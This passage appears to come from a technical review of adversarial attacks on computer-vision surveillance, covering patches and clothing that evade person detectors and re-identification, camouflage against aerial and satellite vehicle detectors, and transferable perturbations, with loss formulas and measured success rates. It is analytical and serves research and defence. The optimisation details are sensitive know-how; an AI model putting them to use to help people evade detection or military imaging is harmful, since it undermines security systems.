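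In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (March 2026) tested evasion on whole-body pedestrian images, despite the title's reference to faces. They measured their main impersonation result on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained a generator that takes a picture of the attacker and one of the target and outputs a patch in a single pass, so an attacker doesn't need a new optimisation for each target. For evasion, the generator learns to reduce the similarity between the patched image and the original.

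They trained the generator against OSNet, a small re-identification network, and then tried the patches on a ResNet-50 that it had not seen. The mAP values in the evasion test were:

| Patch | OSNet (white-box) | ResNet-50 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Adversarial | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 5% | 43% |

The study's test with a random patch shows that merely covering part of the picture explains little of the damage. The natural-looking version, the one a person could wear without attracting attention, transferred poorly. The ResNet-50 still ranked the right person first in 87% of searches. Making the patch a third as large also weakened the attack, raising mAP to 60%.

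Impersonation succeeded in 27% of attempts against FaceNet, a face recognition model. An attempt counted as a success if the patched face's similarity to the target's face exceeded a threshold. On average, that similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.48, but the patched face's similarity to the attacker's own face was still 0.69. A system that looks for the closest match would presumably still return the attacker in many cases. The 27% can't be compared with the 47.1% from *advPattern*, which measured how often a target's whole-body image ranked first.

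All of these tests were digital, and Claudel and colleagues leave physical trials to future work. They pasted the patch at a random place in the image, not necessarily on the person. The results therefore provide little evidence about clothing so far.

### Hiding from the person detector

An attacker can also avoid the matching step by hiding from the person detector that runs before it. A re-identification model can't rank someone the detector has missed, and a top-down pose estimator can't locate that person's joints.

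The attacker minimises a simple loss, the detector's confidence in the predicted box that overlaps most with the wearer's true position. The attacker doesn't need photographs from the real cameras or another person to impersonate, and the same design can work for different wearers. But in video, the detector gets dozens of frames per second in which to find the wearer, and one detection may be enough to produce a usable crop.

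Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised a shirt, trousers and hat over whole walking sequences. They simulated how the cloth moves, rendered the walker from many angles, and gave the most weight to the frames with the highest detection confidence. A frame's weight is proportional to exp(2*c*), where *c* is its detection confidence, so a frame with a confidence of 0.9 counts about five times as much as one with 0.1.

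The clothes have two reported success rates: the average share of frames in which the detector fails, and the share of clips in which it fails from beginning to end. Against the detector YOLOv3, the simulated clothes reached 94.7% on the first measure and 73.6% on the second. The real clothes reached 86.2% and 39.6%, so the detector found the wearer at least once in most of the real clips.

Zhou and colleagues also made versions without some of the method's parts and filmed 48 clips of each:

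| Version worn | Frames missed | Clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Optimised frame by frame | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Optimising frame by frame worsens the result on the first measure by 15 percentage points, but it makes continuous concealment almost impossible. An average over frames can therefore obscure this failure, which matters most to someone trying to stay out of a database.

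In these clips, detections and misses come in long runs that depend on the wearer's pose and the camera's angle. Each clip has about 180 frames. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 0.862, a clip without any detection would almost never occur, yet 19 of the 48 clips had none.

The clips lasted only about three seconds. The camera hung 2.5 to 3 metres high and pointed steeply down at a person who started 3 metres away, which may be why the hat helped so much. The garments also worked against detectors not used in their design. YOLOv8 missed the person in 84.1% of frames, and Deformable DETR, a transformer, did so in 62.8%.

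Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, aimed for clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. They built the print from small tiles, optimising both the shapes in each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. In simulation, the clothing evaded detection in 86.2% of images on average across several detectors, and in 97.5% for YOLOv5. Repeating an older attack pattern over the whole outfit was nearly as effective, at up to 97.2%, so the new method's main advantage is a more natural appearance, at least on this detector.

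Distance weakened the effect, as it had in *advPattern*:

| Simulated distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 95.9% | 16.8% |
| 6 m | 93.0% | 30.1% |
| 7.5 m | 71.8% | 30.1% |
| 9 m | 60.8% | 32.2% |

At 9 metres, random camouflage escaped detection in almost a third of the images, so roughly half of the measured success at that distance may not depend on adversarial design. *AdvTiles* reports success above 90% at most viewing angles for clothes worn in front of a real camera, but the main text doesn't state the number of wearers or the distance.

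The two studies report conflicting results for older garments. Zhou and colleagues measured success rates of 80.7% for AdvTexture, a design from 2022, and 40.8% for AdvCaT, one from 2023. In *AdvTiles*, AdvCaT had the higher rate, 73.6% against 39.1% for AdvTexture, although AdvTexture reached 96.9% when its pattern covered the whole outfit. The studies used different detectors, camera angles and ways of applying the patterns. A garment's success rate describes one such combination and may not hold under another camera.

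*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that the effect of printed patches on YOLO detectors depended strongly on brightness and hue, as well as on size, position and rotation. A print that works only in visible light can also fail against a thermal camera. To address this, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) presents clothing that evaded detectors combining visible and thermal images in tests with five volunteers. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defenses against such attacks.

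Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) judge that earlier patches, designed from a few separate views, have affected deployed surveillance systems much less than expected because they rarely keep working through continuous video. Their paper, *AdvSerial*, used a loss that rewards long runs of consecutive missed detections by cameras mounted high above a road or square. The resulting garments had a physical success rate of 74.8% against YOLOv5 and lowered its average confidence from 84.3% to 39.4%.

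## Patches and camouflage against aerial object detectors from 2020

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) took a published method for hiding people from person detectors and applied it to parked aircraft. They were concerned with military drones, which record more images than people can look through, so software searches the images first and passes its detections to an operator. The operator would easily spot an aircraft with a bright square on it, but may never see the image if the software misses the aircraft.

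### Small patterns on aircraft

The target was YOLOv2, a fast object detector, trained on the DOTA aerial images. YOLO detectors give each predicted box an objectness score, which expresses how confident the detector is that the box contains an object at all. The attacker looks for a pattern *P* that minimises

$$L(P)=\max_k s_k+\delta\cdot\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\gamma\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

where *s*ₖ is the objectness of box *k*. NPS (non-printability score) and TV (total variation) are the usual penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes. Only the highest score in the image counts, so each step works on whichever object is currently easiest to detect. Aircraft can point in any direction, so Adhikari and colleagues rotated the pattern randomly through the full circle at each step. The finished patterns were mostly circular.

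They used 2,200 image tiles to compute the patterns and 850 to test them, and compared each pattern with a patch of random noise of the same size. The scores are average precision in per cent. They used the detector's own detections on the clean images as ground truth, so its score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | Random noise | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
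| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch lowered the detector's score the most, but noise of the same size also cut the score by almost half. The pattern mattered more for the small patch, where it accounted for 56 of the 62 points lost. The attack lost most of its effect when the patch was beside the aircraft. A less colourful version of the small patch was much less effective, and splitting the small patch in two did not help.

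The pattern's effect also depends on its size. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large pattern to the size of the small one, it lowered average precision by only 23.6 points compared with noise.

They did not print any of the patches, but expected printed ones to work about as well because printed patterns had hidden people from detectors. However, those tests used ground-level cameras that were much closer to the target.

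### Printed patches on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches and put them on cars. They trained YOLOv3 on overhead images of cars and attacked it at two sites: a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector's weights, as well as 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park, taken from the same viewpoints as the later test images.

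One design was a rectangle of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground on three sides of the car. With the strips, the attacker doesn't have to alter the car and can drive it into the pattern.

To prepare the patterns for real-world use, Du and colleagues randomly varied their size, angle, brightness and contrast during optimisation and added noise. In some runs they also simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight.

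In the digital test, they pasted the pattern into photographs and measured the average relative drop in each car's objectness score. Outdoors they couldn't take the same photograph twice, so they divided the average score in video frames with the patch by the average in frames without it. Expressed as the share of the score a car keeps, the two measures are roughly comparable:

| Place and patch | Random pattern, digital | Adversarial pattern, digital | Adversarial pattern, printed |
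|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 20 to 34% |
| Street, around the car | 78% | 19% | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, on the roof | 49% | 12% | 21%, 51% and 75% |

(The paper's text puts the physical reductions at 25% to 85%, but the largest in its table is 80%.)

The printed roof patches worked as well on the street as the digital ones did in the digital test. Their six street results, for two cars in sun and shade, parked and moving, average 27%. The patch around the car, which was the best in the digital test, was the worst in the physical one.

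The drone results are much less convincing. Two of the three cars in the car park kept at least as large a share of their detection score as cars with a random pattern did in the digital test. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison, so we can't tell from the drone test how much of the drop came from the optimisation and how much from covering the roof. The third car's score fell far more, but that car stood in the shade and started with a lower score.

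A lower score also doesn't necessarily hide the car. In one example image of the car park, unpatched cars score above 0.9. A car that keeps 75% of such a score still has about 0.68, well above the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used to find cars in their photographs.

They conclude that such attacks are a real threat to satellite image analysis. Their street results support this for a fixed camera 40 metres up, when the attacker has studied its view in advance.

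### A second paper with the same physical results

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats Du and colleagues' physical results, with credit, so its table does not confirm these findings with a second physical experiment. The paper adds new digital tests on the street scene and also reports mAP for them.

The detector's mAP was 56.2 without a patch, 20.0 with a random pattern on the roofs and 6.0 with an adversarial one. The random pattern therefore accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost, a larger share than the objectness scores suggest. A study that compared its patch only with bare roofs would attribute the whole drop to the attack.

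### How many pixels a patch gets

A camera's ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera looking straight down from height *h*, with a focal length of *f* measured in pixels, it is

$$g=\frac{h}{f}$$

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a camera similar to that of a common small drone, with *f* = 711 pixels. From 40 metres, each pixel covers 40/711 metres, or 5.6 centimetres. A high-resolution commercial satellite records about 30 centimetres per pixel. The same objects then have these sizes in the image:

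| Object | Real size | Drone at 40 m | Satellite at 30 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a car | 4.5 m | 80 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Width of a roof patch | 1.2 m | 21 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Width of a ground strip | 0.2 m | 3.6 pixels | 0.7 pixels |
| Small patch on a 40 m airliner | 4 m | 71 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Large patch on a 40 m airliner | 8 m | 143 pixels | 27 pixels |

A roof patch like the one Du and colleagues used would fill a block of about four by three pixels in the satellite image. Each pixel averages the colours in a 30-centimetre square, so the attacker controls only about a dozen colours and any finer pattern is lost. The ground strips are narrower than a pixel, so their colours would mix with the asphalt beside them.

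Aircraft are a more realistic target from orbit because Adhikari and colleagues scaled their patches to the aircraft. On an airliner, however, even their small patch would measure about four by four metres, and their large one about eight by eight.

### Patterns beside the target

Covering an aircraft's surface may be impractical, so some attacks place a pattern on the ground instead. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) reports that patches outside the aircraft reduced average precision by up to 87.9% when the attacker had access to the detector and up to 85.5% without it. These are the largest drops among the tested combinations of detectors. *CBA* (contextual background attack, 2023) also puts the pattern in the background and leaves the aircraft untouched.

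These results seem to conflict with those of Adhikari and colleagues, whose patch beside the aircraft had little effect, but the layouts differed. They used a single small square, whereas the three strips in the street test had almost twice the area of the roof patch and enclosed the car. When Woo and Lee placed strips on only two sides, the average drop in objectness shrank from 86% to 67%, so enclosing the target, or just covering a larger area, seems to help.

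Detectors learn that cars stand on roads and in parking bays, so a pattern can disrupt detection by changing the car's surroundings. Its effect then depends on its exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Woo and Lee suggest that this dependence on position is why the strips did worse outdoors, where the viewpoint shifts and the car never stands exactly in the planned place.

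Lian and colleagues ran their physical tests on scaled-down scenes, as Mei and colleagues later did at 1:400. Scale models can preserve an object's size in the image. An object of length *L* at distance *d* covers *fL*/*d* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, so shrinking *L* and *d* by the same factor leaves the image size unchanged. But tabletop tests don't reproduce haze or the vibration and motion of a camera in flight.

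### Patches that are easy to find

An operator who suspects an attack can also search for the patch. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Van Etten pasted ten patches from earlier studies, including those of Adhikari and colleagues, into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.999 out of 1.

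Van Etten then made 24 new patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses in VisDrone, a collection of drone images taken from widely varying heights and angles. He varied the patches' size, colours and translucency to try to make some hard to detect. He trained a new patch detector on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24.

| F1 score | Without patches | Average of 24 patches | Two black-and-white patches |
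|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the vehicles | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.25 and 0.38 |
| Finding the patches | – | 0.68 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

On average, the patches were easier to detect than vehicles without patches. An operator who runs both a vehicle detector and a patch detector would usually still find a patched vehicle, because the patch shows where it is. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect.

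The two black-and-white patches were exceptions, which Van Etten attributes to how little they resembled the ten training patches. If so, their advantage may last only until the defender adds similar patches to the training set. The attacker could then change the design again, and Van Etten does not say how many patches a defender would need to collect.

Other researchers have tried to make the pattern look natural. Shrestha and colleagues cite a patch for aerial images that imitates rust, which a person might take for ordinary wear. Their own decals kept the outlines of an existing design and used a small set of colours. Such restrictions leave the optimisation less freedom, and with a 1.2-metre patch against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the success rate fell from 4.2% without restrictions to 0.1% with all of them.

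Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could reproduce and compared decals limited to those colours with decals that used a standard set. The limit did not consistently weaken the decals, as the printable ones did better against three of six segmentation models and worse against two of four detectors. In the researchers' tests, neither the weaker colours nor the smaller number of colours explained the difference.

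Flat patches also work only from particular viewpoints, whereas a camouflage texture computed for the object's whole 3D surface fits its shape from every side (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). Such a texture requires repainting or wrapping the entire vehicle, which gives up the patch's main practical advantage.

### Height and viewing angle

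Shrestha and colleagues also measured how far a patch's effect reaches. They rendered a simulated city from heights of 19 to 63 metres and computed a single two-metre decal for all vehicles, heights and times of day. They tested it on a box truck and two pickups that they had not used in the optimisation. They counted an attack as successful if a model found the vehicle in the clean image but not in the altered one. As a control, they repeated every test with an ordinary decal of the same size.

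The decals hardly affected detectors. The adversarial decal's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points above the ordinary decal's, even against RetinaNet, whose weights the attack had used. Against segmentation models the advantage ranged from about 1 point to 60. These are the results for SegFormer-B0, another model whose weights the attack used:

| Height, looking almost straight down | Success | Angle from the vertical, all heights | Success |
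|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% | 0 to 10° | 28.9% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% | 20 to 30° | 17.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% | 40 to 50° | 4.0% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% | 60 to 70° | 0% |

At 63 metres the simulated camera still records about 9 centimetres per pixel, more than three times as fine as a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from only three vehicles and 55 to 68 images per height range. When an attack succeeded, the model often still marked part of the vehicle, but too little to count as a match.

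Du and colleagues had far better results from 40 metres, probably in part because they tuned each pattern to a single place and viewpoint. Shrestha and colleagues tested the effect of such tuning by computing a separate pattern for each of 24 images, which an attacker could do only by knowing the exact picture in advance. Without colour or design restrictions, these patterns made SegFormer-B0 lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 6.5% for an equally unrestricted pattern made for all vehicles.

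For the physical test, they put printed decals on two die-cast models and photographed each scene with and without the decal, from distances equivalent to about 12 to 49 metres. In 21 pairs within the simulated range of heights, the attack never succeeded. With no success in *n* independent attempts, the highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

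which is 13.3% for *n* = 21. The paper's simulated rate for near-vertical views is 12.1%, and at that rate 21 attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The photographs also came from only seven camera positions, so they contain less information than 21 separate attempts. The test rules out a highly reliable attack under these conditions but not an occasional success. The only success came from the closest position, below the simulated range.

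In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett and colleagues report similar results from printed patches placed in desert scenes. The attack was much harder than under the conditions of earlier studies, and they concluded that the real threat may be smaller than those studies suggest.

### Weather

Du and colleagues tested their printed patches only in sun and shade, so their evidence on bad weather comes from digital simulation. Simulated weather made the roof patches only moderately less effective. On the street, the patches reduced objectness by an average of 62% with the weather effects, compared with 71% without them.

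They also found that adding weather to the optimisation made the patches less effective, which they called curious. Woo and Lee repeated the comparison and agreed, but their table supports this conclusion only for objectness, which patches trained without weather lowered more in all six comparisons. Training with weather lowered mAP more in all six. For the strips around the car, mAP was 7.5 without weather training and 4.9 with it. Whether an attacker benefits from training with weather therefore depends on which measure better reflects the attacker's aim.

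Attackers also have less need for a patch in bad weather. Simulated weather alone lowered the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 34.2, and it narrowed the gap between a random and an adversarial roof patch from 14 points to 9.

### Satellite images and repeat visits

The studies that used satellite images did not photograph a printed patch from orbit:

| Study | Images | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Google Earth and satellites | Digital |
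| Van Etten | Drones; satellite tiles for the first patch detector | Digital |
| Du and colleagues | A building at 40 m and a drone at 60 m | Digital and printed, on real cars |
| Lian and colleagues | Aerial images; scaled-down scenes | Digital and physical |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Simulated drone; photographs of model cars | Digital and printed |

A test from orbit would also have to account for repeat visits. Satellites often image a site at an angle so that they can revisit it sooner, and an object stays hidden only if it escapes detection on every pass. The chance of escaping on two passes can't be higher than the chance on the less favourable one. At the success rates Shrestha and colleagues measured for each angle, a vehicle seen once from nearly overhead and once from 45 degrees would escape both times in at most 4% of cases. Designing a pattern from several satellite views helped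 in earlier digital tests by Czaja and colleagues, but their squares were 30 to 50 metres wide.

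## Attacks on models the attacker has not seen, 2020 to 2026

The strongest digital attacks described so far use the target model's weights, which an outsider who can alter images in a surveillance archive or satellite feed will rarely have. Some attackers query the model instead, as in later work on pose estimators, but this can take many queries, and outsiders cannot query a closed surveillance system. The remaining option is to make the noise on a substitute model, so the realism of a digital attack depends largely on how well that noise transfers to the target.

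Transfer is harder in re-identification because, besides the model being new, the people in the search did not appear in the training data. The cameras usually differ too, which changes the angles, light and colours. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* that the result also depends on the gallery. Suppose the noise moves a probe to a distance of 0.8 from the right person's image. The search still succeeds if the nearest stranger in the gallery is 0.9 away, but it fails if a larger gallery holds a stranger at 0.7.

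Papers on transfer usually report a drop rate, the share of its mAP that a system loses:

$$\text{drop rate}=\frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{mAP}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A fall from 80 to 20 is a drop rate of 75%. The mean drop rate summarises this loss over several target models.

### One pattern for many models

In a paper whose final version appeared in 2021, Ding and colleagues computed a single pattern that an attacker can add to any probe image. They call it a "more universal" perturbation, or MUAP, because it should work on many models as well as many images.

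The attack was designed to lower average precision directly, but this measure depends on the order of the results, and sorting has no usable gradient. The attack therefore divides the range of possible distances into bins and counts each gallery image partly towards the two nearest bins. With bins 0.1 apart, an image at a distance of 0.43 counts 0.7 towards the bin at 0.4 and 0.3 towards the bin at 0.5. When the adversarial pattern shifts the distance slightly, these shares change smoothly, and so does the precision computed from them.

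This ranking loss still depends on the substitute model. To make the pattern less specific to that model, Ding and colleagues added a penalty that uses only the altered image *q*′:

$$\sum_i\Big[(q'_{\text{right of }i}-q'_i)^2+(q'_{\text{below }i}-q'_i)^2\Big]$$

On a plain wall, noise that alternates between +10 and −10 from one pixel to the next adds 400 to the sum for each neighbouring pair. Raising the whole area by 10 adds nothing except at its border, so the penalty favours smooth patterns. Designers of printed patches use a similar penalty because cameras blur fine detail. Here it is used because fine-grained noise is thought to depend mostly on peculiarities of one network.

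The table gives drop rates for a pattern computed on a ResNet-50 with ε = 10. All the target models learned from DukeMTMC.

| Substitute's training data | Target | Classification loss | Ranking loss | Ranking loss and smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC | The same ResNet-50 | 84.4% | 98.5% | 92.1% |
| DukeMTMC | DenseNet-121 | 29.8% | 33.6% | 76.0% |
| MSMT17 | ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 83.4% |
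| MSMT17 | DenseNet-121 | 25.3% | 17.8% | 83.0% |

Without the smoothness penalty, a new architecture protects the target much better than new training data does. The ranking loss is clearly the best choice when the attacker has the model, but it is worse than the classification loss in the hardest case. The smoothness penalty weakens the attack by 6 percentage points on the known model and strengthens it by 65 in the last row.

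Smooth patterns from MSMT17 had drop rates between 67% and 96% across all five architectures on models trained on the other two data sets. The patterns also show a human-like silhouette in the middle, much as the universal patterns for pose models contain limbs. Pedestrian crops all have a person in the middle, which may be why a pattern from one data set works on another.

The advantage was smaller in video. Ding and colleagues added one pattern to every frame and attacked models that average features over a clip. When transferred between architectures, the smooth patterns had drop rates of 38% to 87%.

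### Rehearsing on computer-generated people

A pattern can also fail because it fits the cameras of one data set too closely. In *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this with MetaAttack, which simulates the move to new data at every optimisation step.

The rehearsal uses PersonX, a set of 39,852 computer-generated images of 410 people. Its makers could set the pose, viewpoint, lighting and background, so it covers more conditions than a few real cameras do. Each step of the attack has three parts:

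1. Compute the attack loss on real images and take a trial step from the current pattern δ to δ′.
2. Compute the loss of δ′ on PersonX images.
3. Go back to δ and update it with the gradient of both losses together.

$$L_{\text{meta}}(\delta)=L_{\text{real}}(\delta)+L_{\text{PersonX}}(\delta')$$

Because δ′ depends on δ, the second loss favours patterns that still work on PersonX after being adjusted to real images. Simply mixing the two data sets would not favour such patterns.

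With ε = 8, a pattern made from DukeMTMC reduced the mAP of IDE, a simple re-identification model, from 78.2 to 4.9 on Market-1501. It reduced the mAP of the part-based model PCB from 76.7 to 19.5. An earlier universal attack designed for image search had reduced mAP to 8.2 for IDE and 21.6 for PCB.

The rehearsal contributes only a small part of this effect. On MSMT17, where IDE starts from an mAP of 42.3, Yang and colleagues compared these versions of the attack:

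| Images used besides DukeMTMC | Use | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 |
| Market-1501 | Mixed in | 5.1 |
| Market-1501 | Rehearsal | 4.8 |
| PersonX | Mixed in | 4.6 |
| PersonX | Rehearsal | 3.5 |

Both the synthetic images and the rehearsal help, but an ordinary universal pattern already removes 87% of the mAP, so the difference between 5.6 and 3.5 would hardly matter to an attacker.

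The pattern failed in some searches where the person in the probe was partly hidden, and in others where the cameras recorded the same clothes in different colours. A green T-shirt in the probe, for example, looked blue in its closest true match. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the training images, which had few partly hidden people and no comparable colour shifts.

In these tests the substitute and the target had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. The follow-up, *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (2022), adds a colour change that imitates such camera shifts and also targets model types the attacker has not seen.

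### New data and new architectures

An attack that works on models trained on new data may not work on models with a new architecture. The clearest evidence comes from *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which retrained the earlier attacks on the same substitute, an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC, and tested them at ε = 8 in three settings. In the first, the target was another IDE model trained on one of three other data sets. In the second, the targets were eight models with different architectures, trained on the same data as the substitute. In the third, the same eight architectures were trained on Market-1501, so both the data and the architecture were new.

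| Attack | New data | New architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack, noise only | 93.5% | 24.6% | 22.3% |
| Mis-ranking generator | 68.7% | 73.1% | 43.8% |
| MUAP | 81.9% | 69.4% | 48.1% |
| PDCL-Attack | 88.3% | 70.8% | 49.5% |

(The figures are mean drop rates. PDCL-Attack comes from image classification and uses a vision-language model.)

Of the four attacks, MetaAttack performs best on new data and by far the worst on a new architecture. However, Bian and colleagues tested it without its colour change, which is meant to help with this weakness, because they wanted to compare only added noise.

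By contrast, the mis-ranking generator of Wang and colleagues computes separate noise for each image, and this noise transferred better between architectures than between data sets. Its original tests allowed twice the perturbation budget, which makes the attack much stronger. When Yang and colleagues reran it from DukeMTMC to Market-1501, it left the IDE model with an mAP of 28.2 at ε = 8 and 10.3 at ε = 16. Bian and colleagues measured a similar 26.9 at ε = 8 in their own rerun.

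MUAP did much worse in the third setting than in Ding and colleagues' own tests on new data and architectures. Those tests allowed ε = 10 and used a substitute trained on MSMT17, which has fifteen cameras compared with eight in DukeMTMC. The target models also differed. No one has separated these effects, but a drop rate is evidently hard to interpret without knowing the substitute and the perturbation budget.

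Later generative attacks combined the two approaches. *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (2023) trains a generator with meta-learning on several data sets. In 2024, Bian and colleagues also trained a generator with meta-learning, using many simulated attacks to train it for transfer to unseen models.

### Visible, infrared and thermal cameras

Models that match daytime images with infrared ones can make little use of colour, so noise that disrupts colour features may barely affect them. An attacker can tell from a picture which kind of camera took it, but not which kind of model will process it.

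Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification*, a paper from January 2025, designed one attack for all these cases. Their substitute was TOP, a model that takes a visible, a near-infrared and a thermal image of the same person. It processes each in a separate branch before combining the results. They trained one noise generator per type of image with three losses:

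- The first pushes the altered image's features away from the original ones within its own branch.
- The second sends visible images through the infrared branch and infrared images through the visible one, and again pushes the features apart. This imitates a model that relies on what both kinds of image share.
- The third pushes the features away from the person's average features in all three branches, so that the noise doesn't merely move the image to another typical picture of the same person.

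They tested the generators on 14 models with ε = 8. The table gives average mAP, with the best earlier attack for comparison.

| Search | Target models | Clean | Modality Unified Attack | Drop rate | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible probe, visible gallery | 8 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 55.9% | 39.8 |
| Visible probe, infrared gallery | 4 | 60.1 | 45.5 | 24.4% | 42.0 |
| Infrared probe, visible gallery | 4 | 56.4 | 28.8 | 49.0% | 26.6 |
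| All three image types on both sides | 2 | 61.4 | 22.9 | 62.7% | – |

The best earlier attacks in the second and third rows come from CMPS and FSAM, two methods designed for matching visible with infrared images. CMPS combines gradients from both kinds of image into a single universal pattern, while FSAM computes a separate universal pattern for each kind. CMPS was slightly stronger than the unified attack in both search directions, and FSAM was slightly stronger only with infrared probes, so the unified attack's advantage there is breadth rather than strength.

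Visible probes were the hardest to attack when the gallery was infrared. Exchanging the branches raised their drop rate from 10.4% to 24.1%, while the rate for infrared probes rose only from 41.4% to 46.4%. This fits the explanation that much of the effect of ordinary noise on visible images is on colour.

The advantage over MUAP in the first row is less certain because the attacks used different substitute models. The earlier attacks used an IDE model trained on DukeMTMC. With TOP as the substitute, the first loss alone reached 49.0%, about the same as MUAP's 48.1%, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of substitute.

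### Attacking the description of a person

A month later, the same group presented AP-Attack in the paper with the comparison of earlier methods. AP-Attack is based on the idea that all re-identification models must use some of the same cues, such as clothes, hair and bags. Noise that disrupts all these cues should transfer better than noise that disrupts only the cue the substitute model relies on most.

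The attack by Bian and colleagues uses a version of CLIP adapted to re-identification on DukeMTMC. CLIP places images and texts in a shared space so that a picture lies near its description. Their sentence template has five gaps, for the upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. Five small networks learn to fill the gaps from the image with lists of numbers that work like words in CLIP's text encoder. Training adjusts the networks until the completed sentence matches pictures of the right person.

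Next, the attacker trains a noise generator against these made-up words. For each gap *i*, the loss is

$$\big[\lVert S'_i-S^{n}_i\rVert_2-\lVert S'_i-S_i\rVert_2+\alpha\big]_+$$

where *S* is the word for the original image, *S*′ the word for the altered image, and *S*ⁿ the least similar word among the other images in the batch. The loss reaches zero when the altered image's word is closer to the dissimilar one than to its own original by at least the margin α. A sixth loss of the same form acts on the features of the IDE substitute.

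AP-Attack reached mean drop rates of 89.9% on new data, 89.4% on a new architecture and 72.4% on both together. MetaAttack did better on new data alone. The paper's headline gain of 22.9% is in percentage points, the difference between 72.4% and PDCL-Attack's 49.5%. The eight models' average mAP was 21.2 under AP-Attack and 38.7 under PDCL-Attack.

Most of the improvement comes from adding CLIP rather than from describing separate attributes, as the paper's own tests show:

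| Features under attack | Mean drop rate, both new |
|---|---|
| IDE substitute only | 40.3% |
| Also CLIP's features for the whole image | 63.6% |
| Also one text description of the whole person | 66.2% |
| Also the five attribute words | 72.4% |

(Each of the last three rows adds one kind of CLIP feature to the substitute.)

Attacking CLIP's image features as well adds 23 points, and switching to attribute words adds another 9. Noise computed on several models often transfers better, so a fair test of how much of the gain depends on language would pair IDE with a second ordinary re-identification model instead of CLIP.

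The two transformer-based target models were the most robust, keeping about 44% of their clean mAP on average, compared with about 21% for the other six. In a separate test on Market-1501, the attacker used a model closely related to the CLIP-based target, but the target still ranked the right person first in 40.8% of searches, down from 95.5% without the attack.

### Substitutes for satellite classifiers

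In satellite scene classification, the classes usually stay the same between training and use, so most work on transfer concentrates on the architecture. In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) cite an experiment in which noise generated using the older network AlexNet fooled AlexNet but had little effect on ResNet and DenseNet. They noticed that the early layers of these networks still produce similar features, because these layers preserve much of the image's spatial detail, so they attacked an early layer instead of the final class scores.

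The attacker needs a direction in which to push the early features. For this, the Mixup attack averages images from *n* different classes into one:

$$\tilde{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i$$

The attack averages ten images (*n* = 10) into a blur that belongs to no particular class. It then alters the target image to bring its early features closer to those of the blur, while a second loss makes the substitute model's classification worse. The Mixcut version instead stacks ten horizontal strips from different images.

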